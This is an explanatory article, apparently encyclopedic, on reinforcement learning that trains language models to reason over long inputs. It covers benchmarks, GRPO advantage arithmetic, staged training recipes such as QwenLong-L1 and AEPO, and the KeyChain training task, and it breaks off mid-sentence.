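# Reinforcement learning for reasoning over long inputs

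## Long inputs, how models fail on them, and how the training works

Long-context reinforcement learning trains language models to answer questions about very long texts. The model attempts a question, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Several research groups adopted the method in 2025, when models could already accept large collections of documents as input but reasoned over them less reliably than over a page or two.

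Researchers measure inputs in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and the input can fill up to 922,000 of them, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

Suppose an analyst gives a model 100,000 tokens of a company's annual filings and asks how fast revenue from the continuing business grew between 2023 and 2024. Near the start, the 2023 filing gives revenue of $840 million. About 60,000 tokens later, a footnote discloses that $40 million of this came from a division the company has since sold. The 2024 figure for the continuing business, $920 million, is in a table near the end. The model has to find all three figures, subtract $40 million from $840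 million, and compare the resulting $800 million with $920 million to get 15%. A model that misses the footnote will compare $840 million with $920 million and answer 9.5%, which is wrong but looks plausible.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits long-input questions into the same three steps. Its example asks for the combined population of Germany's three most populous land neighbors that were not founding members of the EU. The model must find the neighbors and their populations in a pile of web pages, exclude the founding members, and add up the populations of the three largest that remain. A question that needs facts from several passages is called a multi-hop question. Identifying the passages an answer depends on is called grounding, and the rest of the input is distractor text. In the filings, much of the distractor text would look relevant, such as revenue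 for other years or divisions, and other footnotes.

### Three different failures

A model can miss evidence that is in the input. It can also find the evidence but reason worse about it because the input is long. And it can do worse because the task is spread over several messages, as when the analyst asks about revenue growth and says two messages later to exclude the sold division. Researchers call this last failure getting lost in conversation. It can occur in an exchange of a few hundred tokens, so there is no obvious reason to expect training on long documents to fix it.

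The needle test, the classic check for missed evidence, hides a short fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Xu and colleagues note that recent models have largely mastered the simplest form, but models still rely heavily on matching words between the question and the text. MRCR is harder because it fills the input with near-identical exchanges, several of them on the same topic, and asks the model to reproduce a particular one by its order of appearance. Keywords match all the candidates, so the model has to find each of them and keep count. The requested passage is always in the input and the task requires no calculation beyond counting, so a low score is fairly clear evidence of a retrieval problem.

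In a version with eight such needles, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

We need a different experiment to show that length does harm even when retrieval succeeds. Du, Tian and colleagues (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025) started from short problems that models mostly solve: school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, small programming tasks, and sums of three numbers picked from a list of fifty. They inserted filler between each problem's evidence and its question, keeping the evidence in one block at the start, where models find it most easily. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word and counted any deviation as a failure.

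At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, as well as it did without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the number sums, accuracy had already dropped by 59% with only about 7,000 tokens of input, while the recitation score dropped by 8%.

The filler in that run consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank space, but accuracy still fell, by 48% on the sums at 30,000 tokens. In one transcript, the model correctly writes that x2 equals 100, then a few lines later writes that it does not have the value of x2. Du and colleagues also moved the evidence to the end, next to the question, and Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model's computation could not use it, which left the gap in position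 between evidence and question as the only difference from the short problem. Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming.

Masking rules out distraction about as well as an experiment can. Du and colleagues link the result to earlier work that attributes such losses to training, in which models see some positions far more often than others. If that is the cause, the weakness is learned, and further training might remove it.

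It is less certain how far the finding extends, because the masking and recitation tests covered only two small open models. Du and colleagues tested the commercial models of the time only with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. Length alone can therefore hurt performance, but the effect varies a good deal between models.

These experiments led Du and colleagues to try a simple remedy, in which the model copies out the relevant passages and then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those passages. For Mistral-7B, the other small open model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics at about 26,000 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's score on a set of document questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. The method depends on accurate copying, because anything the model leaves out, such as a footnote,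 is unavailable when it solves the problem.

### How frontier models score in 2026

Current models do much better, but most still decline as inputs grow. Besides MRCR, developers often report GraphWalks, a test that fills the input with a long list of links between the nodes of a network. One part asks which nodes a breadth-first search (BFS) reaches after a given number of steps outward from a starting point. Another asks only for a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. Agentpedia reports the GraphWalks scores below from the system card (a developer's account of its tests) that Anthropic published in June 2026.

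| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5 (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks BFS | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks BFS | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

OpenAI cut the drop on MRCR from 17.7 points to 3.7 within one generation. Anthropic's drop on GraphWalks shrank less, from 17.8 points to 11.7. The type of task seems to matter. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 nearly solved the "parents" questions, which involve looking up direct links in a huge list, with a score of 97.5. It scored 79.4 at the same length on BFS, which requires chaining one lookup onto the next.

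GPT-6 Astra shows a similar split. It is nearly perfect on MRCR but scored 71.8% on GraphWalks in an October 2026 comparison reported in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% in the same comparison. The newspaper doesn't give an input length for these scores, so they rank the models but don't show whether performance declines as inputs get longer.

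Anthropic has since switched to a test closer to ordinary work. ProgramBench is the only long-context test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. An agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code, in sessions that run up to the full million tokens. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. The score pools sessions of all lengths, so it measures how well a model handles long work but not how much the length itself reduces performance.

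None of these figures shows how much reinforcement learning alone contributed. OpenAI, for instance, credits GPT-6 Astra to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Measuring the effect of a particular recipe requires smaller open models, which researchers can test before and after training. Xu and colleagues tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Before any long-context training, the largest scored 66.0 on GraphWalks, with inputs of up to 130,000 tokens.

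### Learning from imitation and learning from checked answers

The simpler way to teach a model a new skill is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of an example, given everything before it. *QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen et al., 2025), the first recipe for long-context reinforcement learning, took its SFT examples from a stronger model and kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. SFT is stable and takes comparatively little compute, but it requires good example responses and teaches the model to reproduce them rather than find better ones.

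Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. It needs questions whose answers a machine can check. For the filings question, training would run as follows:

1. The model receives the filings and the question and writes several complete responses, called rollouts. Sampling is partly random, so the rollouts differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the reference answer, 15%, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is the answer reward. The checker may be a few lines of code or, where correct answers can vary in wording, a second language model acting as judge.
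3. An algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse each rollout did than some standard of comparison.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less so.

The cycle then repeats with new questions and the slightly changed model.

### The arithmetic of GRPO

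Most long-context recipes compute the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and r the list of all rewards in its group, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question. Say that two of the eight answer 15% and six answer something else. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

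Other splits of the group give other values:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

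A lone success on a hard question pushes the model strongly toward what that rollout did, and a lone mistake on an easy question pushes it away just as strongly. When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every advantage zero. The group then contributes no update, even though the model has processed the whole input and generated eight responses.

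This waste can be large. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability that all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That happens in about one group in ten at p = 25% and two in three at p = 5%, nearly always because every rollout failed.

Longer inputs tend to lower p and increase the compute each group needs, so choosing questions carefully is important in long-context training. Wan and colleagues describe a variant of GRPO called DAPO that removes groups whose rewards do not vary. Xu and colleagues filtered questions before training. They had a 30-billion-parameter model try each candidate question four times and kept only the 14,069 with mixed results.

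The update itself works token by token. Let ρ be the probability that the current model gives to a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the rollout. GRPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. If the advantage A is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that point there is nothing more to gain, and this keeps one batch of rollouts from dragging the model too far. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, makes a single update per batch. In that case ρ equals 1 and the clipping never takes effect. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Wan and colleagues drop this penalty to leave the model freer to explore, and the other two recipes omit it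 as well.

All tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so the training signal is crude. If a rollout finds the footnote and sets up the right comparison but makes an error in the division, each of its tokens gets −0.58, including those that quote the footnote. If another rollout misses the footnote but reaches 15% through two errors that cancel out, each of its tokens gets +1.73. Over thousands of questions, such accidents should partly average out, since finding the evidence raises the chance of a correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether this happens fast enough. According to several studies cited by Xu and colleagues, the answer reward is too sparse to teach a model where to look in a long input. Xu and colleagues themselves argue that choosing better training questions solves much of the problem.

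### Why long inputs favor GRPO

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can assign credit more finely. It trains a second network alongside the model, called a value network, to estimate at each token how much reward the response will earn from there. A token's advantage then reflects whether the outcome was better or worse than the estimate at that point. In principle, PPO could reward the tokens where the model found the footnote and penalize those where it got the division wrong.

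Wan and colleagues and *QwenLong-L1.5* both conclude that training a value network on long inputs takes too much computation. The value network has to process the same input as the model. Language models process text through attention, in which every token draws on the tokens before it, so the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. Wan and colleagues contrast short tasks of around 4,000 tokens with long ones of around 120,000, which are 30 times as long and need about 900 times as much computation for attention.

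GRPO still has to run and update the model itself on long inputs. But its baseline is the mean reward of rollouts it needs anyway, and during sampling a system can process the shared input once and reuse the result for all eight rollouts. Long-context recipes use GRPO to reduce computation, even though it assigns credit more coarsely.

### What sets it apart from reinforcement learning on mathematics

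RLVR had its first large successes in mathematics and programming, where the problem fits in a paragraph and the model relies on earlier training for the other knowledge it needs. In the notation of Wan and colleagues, the model there writes a response y to a question x. In long-context reinforcement learning, it also receives a long context c, and the correct answer depends on c. The algorithm stays the same, but a reward of 1 should now also reinforce searching the text.

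Unlike math problems, training questions about long inputs must be ones the model can't answer without the documents. If a question asks for a famous company's revenue, the model may remember the figure from earlier training and answer without consulting the filings. The checker would still award a 1, and the update would make the model more likely to answer from memory. *QwenLong-L1.5* guards against this by testing the model on each question without its document and discarding the questions it can still answer.

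A reward of 0 is also harder to interpret when the input is long. In a mathematics problem it points to faulty reasoning, but with a long input the model may instead have missed a passage or misjudged which of two similar passages applied. The answer reward is the same in all three cases.

### The benchmarks

Nine benchmarks recur in this research. Some use real documents, so they resemble the work people want done, but the documents vary in many ways at once. Others are synthetic, which lets their makers control the length of the input and the position of the evidence.

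| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| LongBench v1 | Questions about long documents; training studies mostly use five subsets, which cover Wikipedia articles, stories and scientific papers |
| LongBench v2 | Harder multiple-choice questions about long documents, code repositories and dialogues |
| FRAMES | 824 multi-hop questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles each |
| DocMath | Calculations from figures in long specialized documents such as financial reports |
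| RULER | A synthetic suite of adjustable length, with needle tests, variable tracking and questions about a few relevant documents among many irrelevant ones |
| MRCR | Reproducing one of several near-identical passages, chosen by order of appearance |
| CorpusQA | Questions that require gathering and computing figures across a whole collection of documents |
| LongReason | Short reasoning problems whose conditions lie scattered through a long unrelated text |
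| LongMemEval | Questions about details from a long history of chats between a user and an assistant |

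## Lengthening the input in stages and keeping training stable

Before settling on a recipe, Wan and colleagues compared the training curves of reinforcement learning on short reasoning tasks and on questions about long documents. Training went worse on the long inputs, where the reward rose more slowly, the model's entropy fell further, and the model's distance from its starting point jumped at irregular intervals.

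Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At each position it is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. If the model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, the entropy is 0.69, but it falls to 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts, so it needs some entropy. A model with very low entropy writes eight nearly identical responses, which tend to be all correct or all wrong, and such a group produces no update. Wan and colleagues attribute the slow reward growth to this loss of exploration.

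The usual measure of distance from the starting model is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. A spike in KL divergence means the model's behavior has changed abruptly. Wan and colleagues attribute the spikes to longer responses and to the wide range of input lengths, which make one update differ more from the next. Their curves show these changes happening together but don't isolate the cause.

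### The QwenLong-L1 recipe

Developers often extend a model's context window step by step during its original training, and Wan and colleagues carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. They began with two Qwen models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Both could already reason at length about mathematics, code and science. Training then had three steps:

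1. A warm-up with SFT, on 5,305 questions about documents. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example responses, and the inputs ran to about 20,000 tokens.
2. Reinforcement learning on questions whose input, document included, was at most 20,000 tokens long.
3. Reinforcement learning on inputs of 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, plus the hardest questions from step 2.

The two reinforcement learning steps used the same 1,591 questions. About 600 required calculations from documents such as financial reports. Another 600 were multiple-choice logic questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about real legal, financial and industrial documents. The rest were multi-hop questions.

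Wan and colleagues call the reuse of hard questions retrospective sampling. They define a question's difficulty as 1 / mean(r), where r lists the rewards of a group of rollouts from the model before training. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the difficulty is 4, and if none is, it is infinite. In practice they carried forward only the questions with a mean reward of zero. A question gives GRPO no training signal while every rollout fails, so the method relies on the first round of training to enable the model to solve some of them. As intended, the reused questions lowered the average reward in the second round and raised entropy.

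Wan and colleagues ran the recipe with both GRPO and its variant DAPO. DAPO removes groups of responses with identical rewards. It also raises the upper clipping limit, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster and entropy falls less. It weights every token equally, whereas GRPO weights every response equally, so each token in a long response counts for less. DAPO also deducts up to one point from the reward of responses that approach or exceed the length limit, here 10,000 tokens.

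### The results and their margin of error

The scores below are averages over seven sets of document questions: DocMath, FRAMES and five subsets of LongBench v1.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 64.2 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| 32B | 65.6 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 70.7 |

Six of the seven tests have 200 questions each, and FRAMES has 824. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 70%, that is 3.2 points for a test of 200 questions and 1.6 points for FRAMES. The standard error of the seven-test average is √(6 × 3.2² + 1.6²) / 7, or about 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is up to 1.6 points, and probably somewhat less, because both models answer the same questions.

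The full gains of 4.1 and 5.1 points are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The 32B model's leads of 0.3 points over OpenAI's o3-mini (70.4) and 0.1 points over Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B (70.6) are too small to support Wan and colleagues' claim that it is better than both. The difference between GRPO and DAPO is also too small to favor either. Even the contribution of reinforcement learning to the 32B model is uncertain, because SFT had already supplied about 3 of the 5.1 points. Its contribution is clearer in the 14B model, where SFT added 0.8 points and reinforcement learning added 3.3.

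The inputs were also shorter than readers might expect from the term "long-context". The reinforcement learning questions averaged 11,437 tokens, and the longest had 59,559. Average input length on the tests ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, although a few DocMath and FRAMES inputs exceeded 100,000.

One DocMath question shows how the responses changed with training. A company issues $300 million of notes at 8% interest, with a discount of $7.5 million and expenses of $0.9 million. The question asks for the offering cost plus the first year's interest, which is $8.4 million + $24 million = $32.4 million. A sentence about semi-annual payments starting in October misled the original 14B model, which miscalculated the interest. After SFT, the model kept analyzing irrelevant documents until it ran out of tokens. After reinforcement learning, it began with the same mistake, but checked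 its work, went back and got $32.4 million.

Wan and colleagues used a language model to count four such habits throughout training: looking up passages, setting subgoals, backtracking and verifying. All four became more common during reinforcement learning as scores rose. SFT also made them more common, but without a matching rise in scores, so a model can evidently learn the wording of these habits without getting better at carrying them out.

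### How much the warm-up and the stages added

Wan and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the recipe removed. Training in two stages beat training on all lengths at once with both GRPO and DAPO, and reusing hard questions helped further. In the single-stage runs, entropy collapsed and the KL divergence fluctuated. Staging helped less when the model had SFT first. This may be because SFT and the first stage both help the model get used to answering from documents of moderate length.

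Wan and colleagues found that a longer warm-up led to a lower final score. SFT on 10,000 long-input examples brought the 14B model to 67.1, but reinforcement learning then added only 0.3 points, for a final score of 67.4. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 points to the short-input SFT model, bringing it to 68.2. They conclude that too much SFT can leave a model with habits that reinforcement learning can't improve on.

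The evidence for this is weak. The final scores differ by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The starting point was also not the only difference, because the model with long-input SFT went through reinforcement learning in a single stage, whereas the model that scored 68.2 used the staged GRPO recipe. One could just as well stress that imitation alone, which is simpler and takes less compute, came within 1.1 points of the full recipe.

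Later work raises doubts about how much the recipe would add today. Xu and colleagues used the 1,591 questions to train three newer Qwen3 models with plain GRPO, without a warm-up or stages. Average scores on seven benchmarks changed by +1.7, −0.9 and +2.2 points. The same models gained 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points when trained on the team's own, larger set of questions, again without stages. Staging is therefore not necessary for a sizable gain, at least with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, though Xu and colleagues didn't test whether it would have added anything.

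### Three stages, up to 120,000 tokens

*QwenLong-L1.5* (December 2025) extended staged training to much longer inputs. It started from a newer model that was already trained to reason, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and used a larger and more varied training set. Responses tend to get longer as inputs do, so the Tongyi Lab team raised the output limit along with the input limit. Between stages they again selected questions by difficulty, but this time they measured it under the next stage's length limits.

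| Model | Input limit | Output limit | Average of six benchmarks | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 61.92 | 51.27 | 71.56 |
| Plain GRPO, for comparison | | | 67.24 | 66.92 | 76.87 |
| After stage 1 | 20K | 12K | 69.59 | 76.35 | 75.62 |
| After stage 2 | 60K | 20K | 70.46 | 81.53 | 77.50 |
| After stage 3 | 120K | 50K | 71.59 | 82.69 | 79.38 |

Later steps, which included training the model to keep notes on texts beyond its window, brought the average to 71.82.

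The first stage, with inputs no longer than 20,000 tokens, raised the average score by 7.67 of the 9.67 points gained over all three stages. MRCR rose by 25 points in that stage, which accounts for more than half of that gain. The two stages with longer inputs together added 2.0 points, of which 1.7 came from MRCR and CorpusQA. The average of DocMath, FRAMES and LongBench v1 didn't improve after the first stage. LongBench v2 went from 55.67 to 53.68 and then to 57.65, but with 503 questions its standard error is about 2.2 points.

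Short inputs may teach most of the skill, but this comparison can't confirm it. The first stage of any training tends to produce the easiest gains, and no run started with long inputs or spent the whole training time on short ones. The lead of stage 1 over plain GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of staging either, because the staged runs also balanced the mix of tasks and used a different algorithm, described below. The last stage added 1.1 points, while an input of 120,000 tokens needs 36 times as much attention computation as one of 20,000.

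*LongR* (2026) reports gains split more evenly between the two stages of reinforcement learning, for smaller models that started out weaker. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.64 after SFT, 32.41 after reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and 36.23 after a second stage at 32,000. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 25.65 to 31.56 and then 35.44. Here, too, the second stage added more training as well as longer inputs.

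Researchers still use stages in 2026. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) follows SFT with reinforcement learning at 32,000, 64,000 and then 128,000 tokens, so that the model first learns to select evidence in shorter documents. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses only two stages. For the first 20% of updates, it leaves out inputs above 16,000 tokens and questions that need more than three pieces of evidence, then trains on everything. The paper explains that very long inputs produce many invalid responses and noisy rewards early in training.

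### Why wrong answers resemble right ones

The stages control what the model reads, but the Tongyi Lab team found a second source of instability in how GRPO penalizes wrong responses. On a long-input question, every rollout has to start from the same few passages, so a wrong response may share most of its steps with a right one.

To measure this, the team compared correct and incorrect responses using ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. The overlap was 45.4 on DocMath, where inputs averaged 20,100 tokens, and 27.7 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where inputs averaged 180 tokens. The tests also differ in subject matter. Responses about financial reports will repeat the same names and figures, which raises the overlap regardless of the report's length. The overlap causes problems for training whatever its source.

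In one of the team's examples, a question asks for a seven-step calculation with dates and counts from several articles. The correct response ends with 2007 − 12 = 1995. The incorrect one follows nearly the same steps but ends with 2008 − 12 = 1996, notices that the first number should have been 2007, and gives 1996 anyway. In another, the model works out that some property sales made up 145.7% of a company's net cash from investing. It decides that a percentage above 100 is impossible and answers 55. (Net cash can be smaller than the proceeds of the sales, because other investments use up cash.)

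Because all tokens of a response share one advantage, GRPO also penalizes the correct steps in a wrong response. Rollouts word the same step differently, so a phrasing that happens to occur in a correct response gains probability, while one that occurs in a wrong response loses it. The model then learns a preference between phrasings that has nothing to do with the answer. These updates would cancel out if all eight rollouts contained the same opening word for word.

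The noise is greatest where the model is unsure. When GRPO adjusts a token to which the model gave probability p, the token's score changes in proportion to A(1 − p). The change is therefore 70 times as large for a token with a probability of 30% as for one with a probability of 99%. In wrong responses, the Tongyi Lab team found a rank correlation of 0.96 between a token's entropy and the size of its gradient, meaning its contribution to the update. Uncertain tokens are often where the model tries a new approach or reconsiders an old one, so penalizing them heavily could discourage it from correcting itself.

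### Switching penalties off and on

The team first tried removing some of the penalties, a method they call negative gradient clipping. They tested it with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the same six benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.79 |
| Plain GRPO | 56.07 |
| No penalty on low-entropy tokens | 55.56 |
| No penalty on high-entropy tokens | 57.02 |
| No penalty on low-entropy responses, after 30 steps | 56.66 |
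| The same, after 40 steps | 55.47 |
| No penalty on high-entropy responses | 57.36 |
| AEPO | 59.36 |

Sparing uncertain tokens or responses from penalties worked better than sparing confident ones, as the argument implies, since confident mistakes are worth penalizing. Most of these differences are between one and two points, so the order is suggestive at best. Removing too many penalties made entropy collapse, and one of the runs got worse between steps 30 and 40.

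Rewards lower entropy, and penalties raise it. Rewarding a response concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write, while penalizing one moves probability from the chosen tokens to all the others, including nonsense. In another of the team's examples, a response reaches the right result, then breaks down into disconnected words before giving a different answer. In *EAPO* (2026), which tested open-ended questions, training only on good responses made entropy collapse, and training only on bad ones made it explode.

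Adaptive Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization (AEPO), the algorithm in *QwenLong-L1.5*, regulates entropy by choosing when to train on rollouts with negative advantages. It sets an upper and a lower bound for the average entropy of a batch. When entropy rises above the upper bound, AEPO drops these rollouts and updates the model only on those that did better than their group's average. The model is then in effect imitating its own successes, and entropy falls. When entropy drops below the lower bound, AEPO includes the rollouts with negative advantages again.

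Two bounds are needed because entropy can drift in either direction. Wan and colleagues had seen it fall too far on long inputs. In the later project, which used a different starting model and a mixture of tasks, entropy under plain GRPO rose too quickly. Nobody has established which change reversed the direction, so a fixed correction that suited one project could have harmed the other.

AEPO raised the 4B model's average by 3.29 points over plain GRPO, more than any of the fixed rules. The comparison doesn't show whether the AEPO run also used task balancing, which had brought the same model to 58.62 without AEPO. On the 30B model, AEPO kept entropy within a stable range and let training continue for more steps without getting worse. The team considers the underlying problem unsolved. AEPO controls when wrong responses are ignored, but it doesn't identify which step in a response was wrong.

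Better training questions can matter as much as the algorithm. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model with plain GRPO on their own questions and averaged 62.2 across six benchmarks, while the same model trained with AEPO on the Tongyi Lab data averaged 59.4. The whole lead comes from MRCR, where the GRPO model scored 67.5 and the AEPO model 47.9. On the other five benchmarks, the AEPO model averaged slightly higher, 61.7 to 61.1. At 30 billion parameters, AEPO also led overall, 71.2 to 69.8.

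Lv and colleagues then tried a milder way of limiting penalties. They multiplied positive advantages by w = exp(0.5 − p), where p is roughly the share of rollouts that succeed, and divided negative ones by w. On a question that one rollout in eight gets right, w is 1.45, so the success counts 45% more and each failure 31% less. On a question that seven in eight get right, each success counts 31% less and the failure 45% more. This and a change in how they scaled rewards across tasks raised the 4B model's score from 62.2 to 63.0, a gain too small to be sure of.

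### Updating only part of the attention weights

*LongAct* (Ping, Chen et al., 2026) restricts which weights the training changes and leaves the rewards and penalties as they are. In the attention part of a language model, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. Ping and colleagues noticed that on long inputs, a few positions in these vectors consistently hold much larger values than the rest. Earlier research had linked such large values to the use of information from the input rather than facts learned in training.

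At each training step, LongAct ranks the positions by size within each attention head (one of the units that perform this matching in parallel). Of the query and key weights, it updates only those that produce the top 30%. The rest of the model trains as usual, and the finished model runs like any other.

Ping and colleagues compared LongAct with ordinary DAPO on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, using the QwenLong-L1 questions and 1,000 others. On LongBench v2, LongAct raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 32.80 to 36.73 and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 30.42 to 34.24. Its lead was smaller on RULER at 128,000 tokens: 1.5 points for the larger model and 1.4 for the smaller.

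A control experiment supports the choice of weights. The 8B model scored 28.63 when Ping and colleagues updated a random selection of query and key weights, and 29.82 when they updated the weights behind the smallest values. Both scores are lower than the score from updating everything, so the benefit can't come just from changing fewer weights.

The size of the gain is less certain. The standard error on LongBench v2 is about 2.1 points per model, and Ping and colleagues evaluated with a single random seed. They also picked the 30% share using LongBench v2 itself. With a 20% share, the 8B model scored 32.41, no better than ordinary DAPO, and with 40% it scored 35.98. The similar gain in the 4B model is the best reason to think the effect is real.

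Ping and colleagues also tested how much a model depends on the large values by replacing them with the overall average. The model then answered none of the 503 LongBench v2 questions correctly. When they replaced the smallest 30% of values instead, it answered 108 (21%) correctly. Random guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the model needs the small values too.

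## Training tasks that hide the question

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the training questions, whereas staged inputs, entropy control and selective weight updates change how a model trains on a given set of questions. The team, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia, wanted questions that a model could answer only by reasoning over a long text. Other researchers had lengthened existing questions by adding irrelevant documents, but an ordinary question names the people or places it is about, so the model can still go straight to the passages that mention them.

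KeyChain, the team's training task, makes the shortcut harder to use by hiding the question. The prompt gives the model a random identifier, and the model has to follow a chain of identifiers through the text to find the question.

### How KeyChain works

Wang and colleagues began with 277,000 multi-hop questions from three public datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question came with a short set of documents. Qwen2.5-32B tried every question eight times, and the team discarded the questions it got right every time or never, which left 72,000. They then added documents from the discarded questions to bring each remaining question's set to about 16,000 tokens.

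Finally, they inserted chains of links at random places in the text. Each link pairs an identifier (a string of 32 random digits and letters) with the next identifier, except the last, which pairs an identifier with a question. One chain leads to the original question, and several false chains lead to questions from other examples.

Here is a miniature version, with shorter identifiers, invented facts and a single false chain:

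| Document | Content | Inserted link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Lind, a novelist, was born in Tarnby. | 7F3A → C21B |
| 2 | The Orrin Railway opened in 1881. | 31D8 → A66F |
| 3 | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Ada Lind. | 5C02 → "Which company built the Orrin Railway?" |
| 4 | Tarnby is a market town on the River Mell. | E905 → "Which river flows through the birthplace of the author of *The Salt Road*?" |
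| 5 | Hallam & Sons built the Orrin Railway. | A66F → 5C02 |
| 6 | The River Sarn flows through Dunmore. | C21B → E905 |

The prompt tells the model to start from 7F3A, find the question and answer it. The model has to:

1. find the link that starts with 7F3A, in document 1, which leads to C21B;
2. find the link that starts with C21B, in document 6, which leads to E905;
3. find the link that starts with E905, in document 4, which gives the question about the river;
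4. learn from document 3 that Ada Lind wrote *The Salt Road*;
5. learn from document 1 that she was born in Tarnby;
6. learn from document 4 that Tarnby is on the River Mell, and answer "Mell".

The false chain runs from 31D8 through A66F and 5C02 to the question about the railway. A model that skips the tracing and answers the first question it sees will reply "Hallam & Sons" and earn no reward, because that answers the wrong question.

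Following a link only requires matching identical identifiers. The task is difficult because the model must follow several links in a row without a mistake and then answer a multi-hop question. Hiding the question also gives some protection against answering from memory, since even a model that already knows the answer has to search the text to find the question. Once it has found the question, though, it can answer from memory without using the documents.

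### The training mix and the three stages

The full training set has about 21,000 examples: 7,500 KeyChain questions, 7,500 ordinary multi-hop questions with padded documents, 1,024 retrieval exercises that hide facts in the text of books, and 5,000 short mathematics problems meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The mathematics problems seem to have done so, since scores on general knowledge and mathematics held steady or rose slightly.

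QwenLong-L1 made the inputs longer from stage to stage. LoongRL keeps its long inputs at roughly 16,000 tokens and makes the problems harder:

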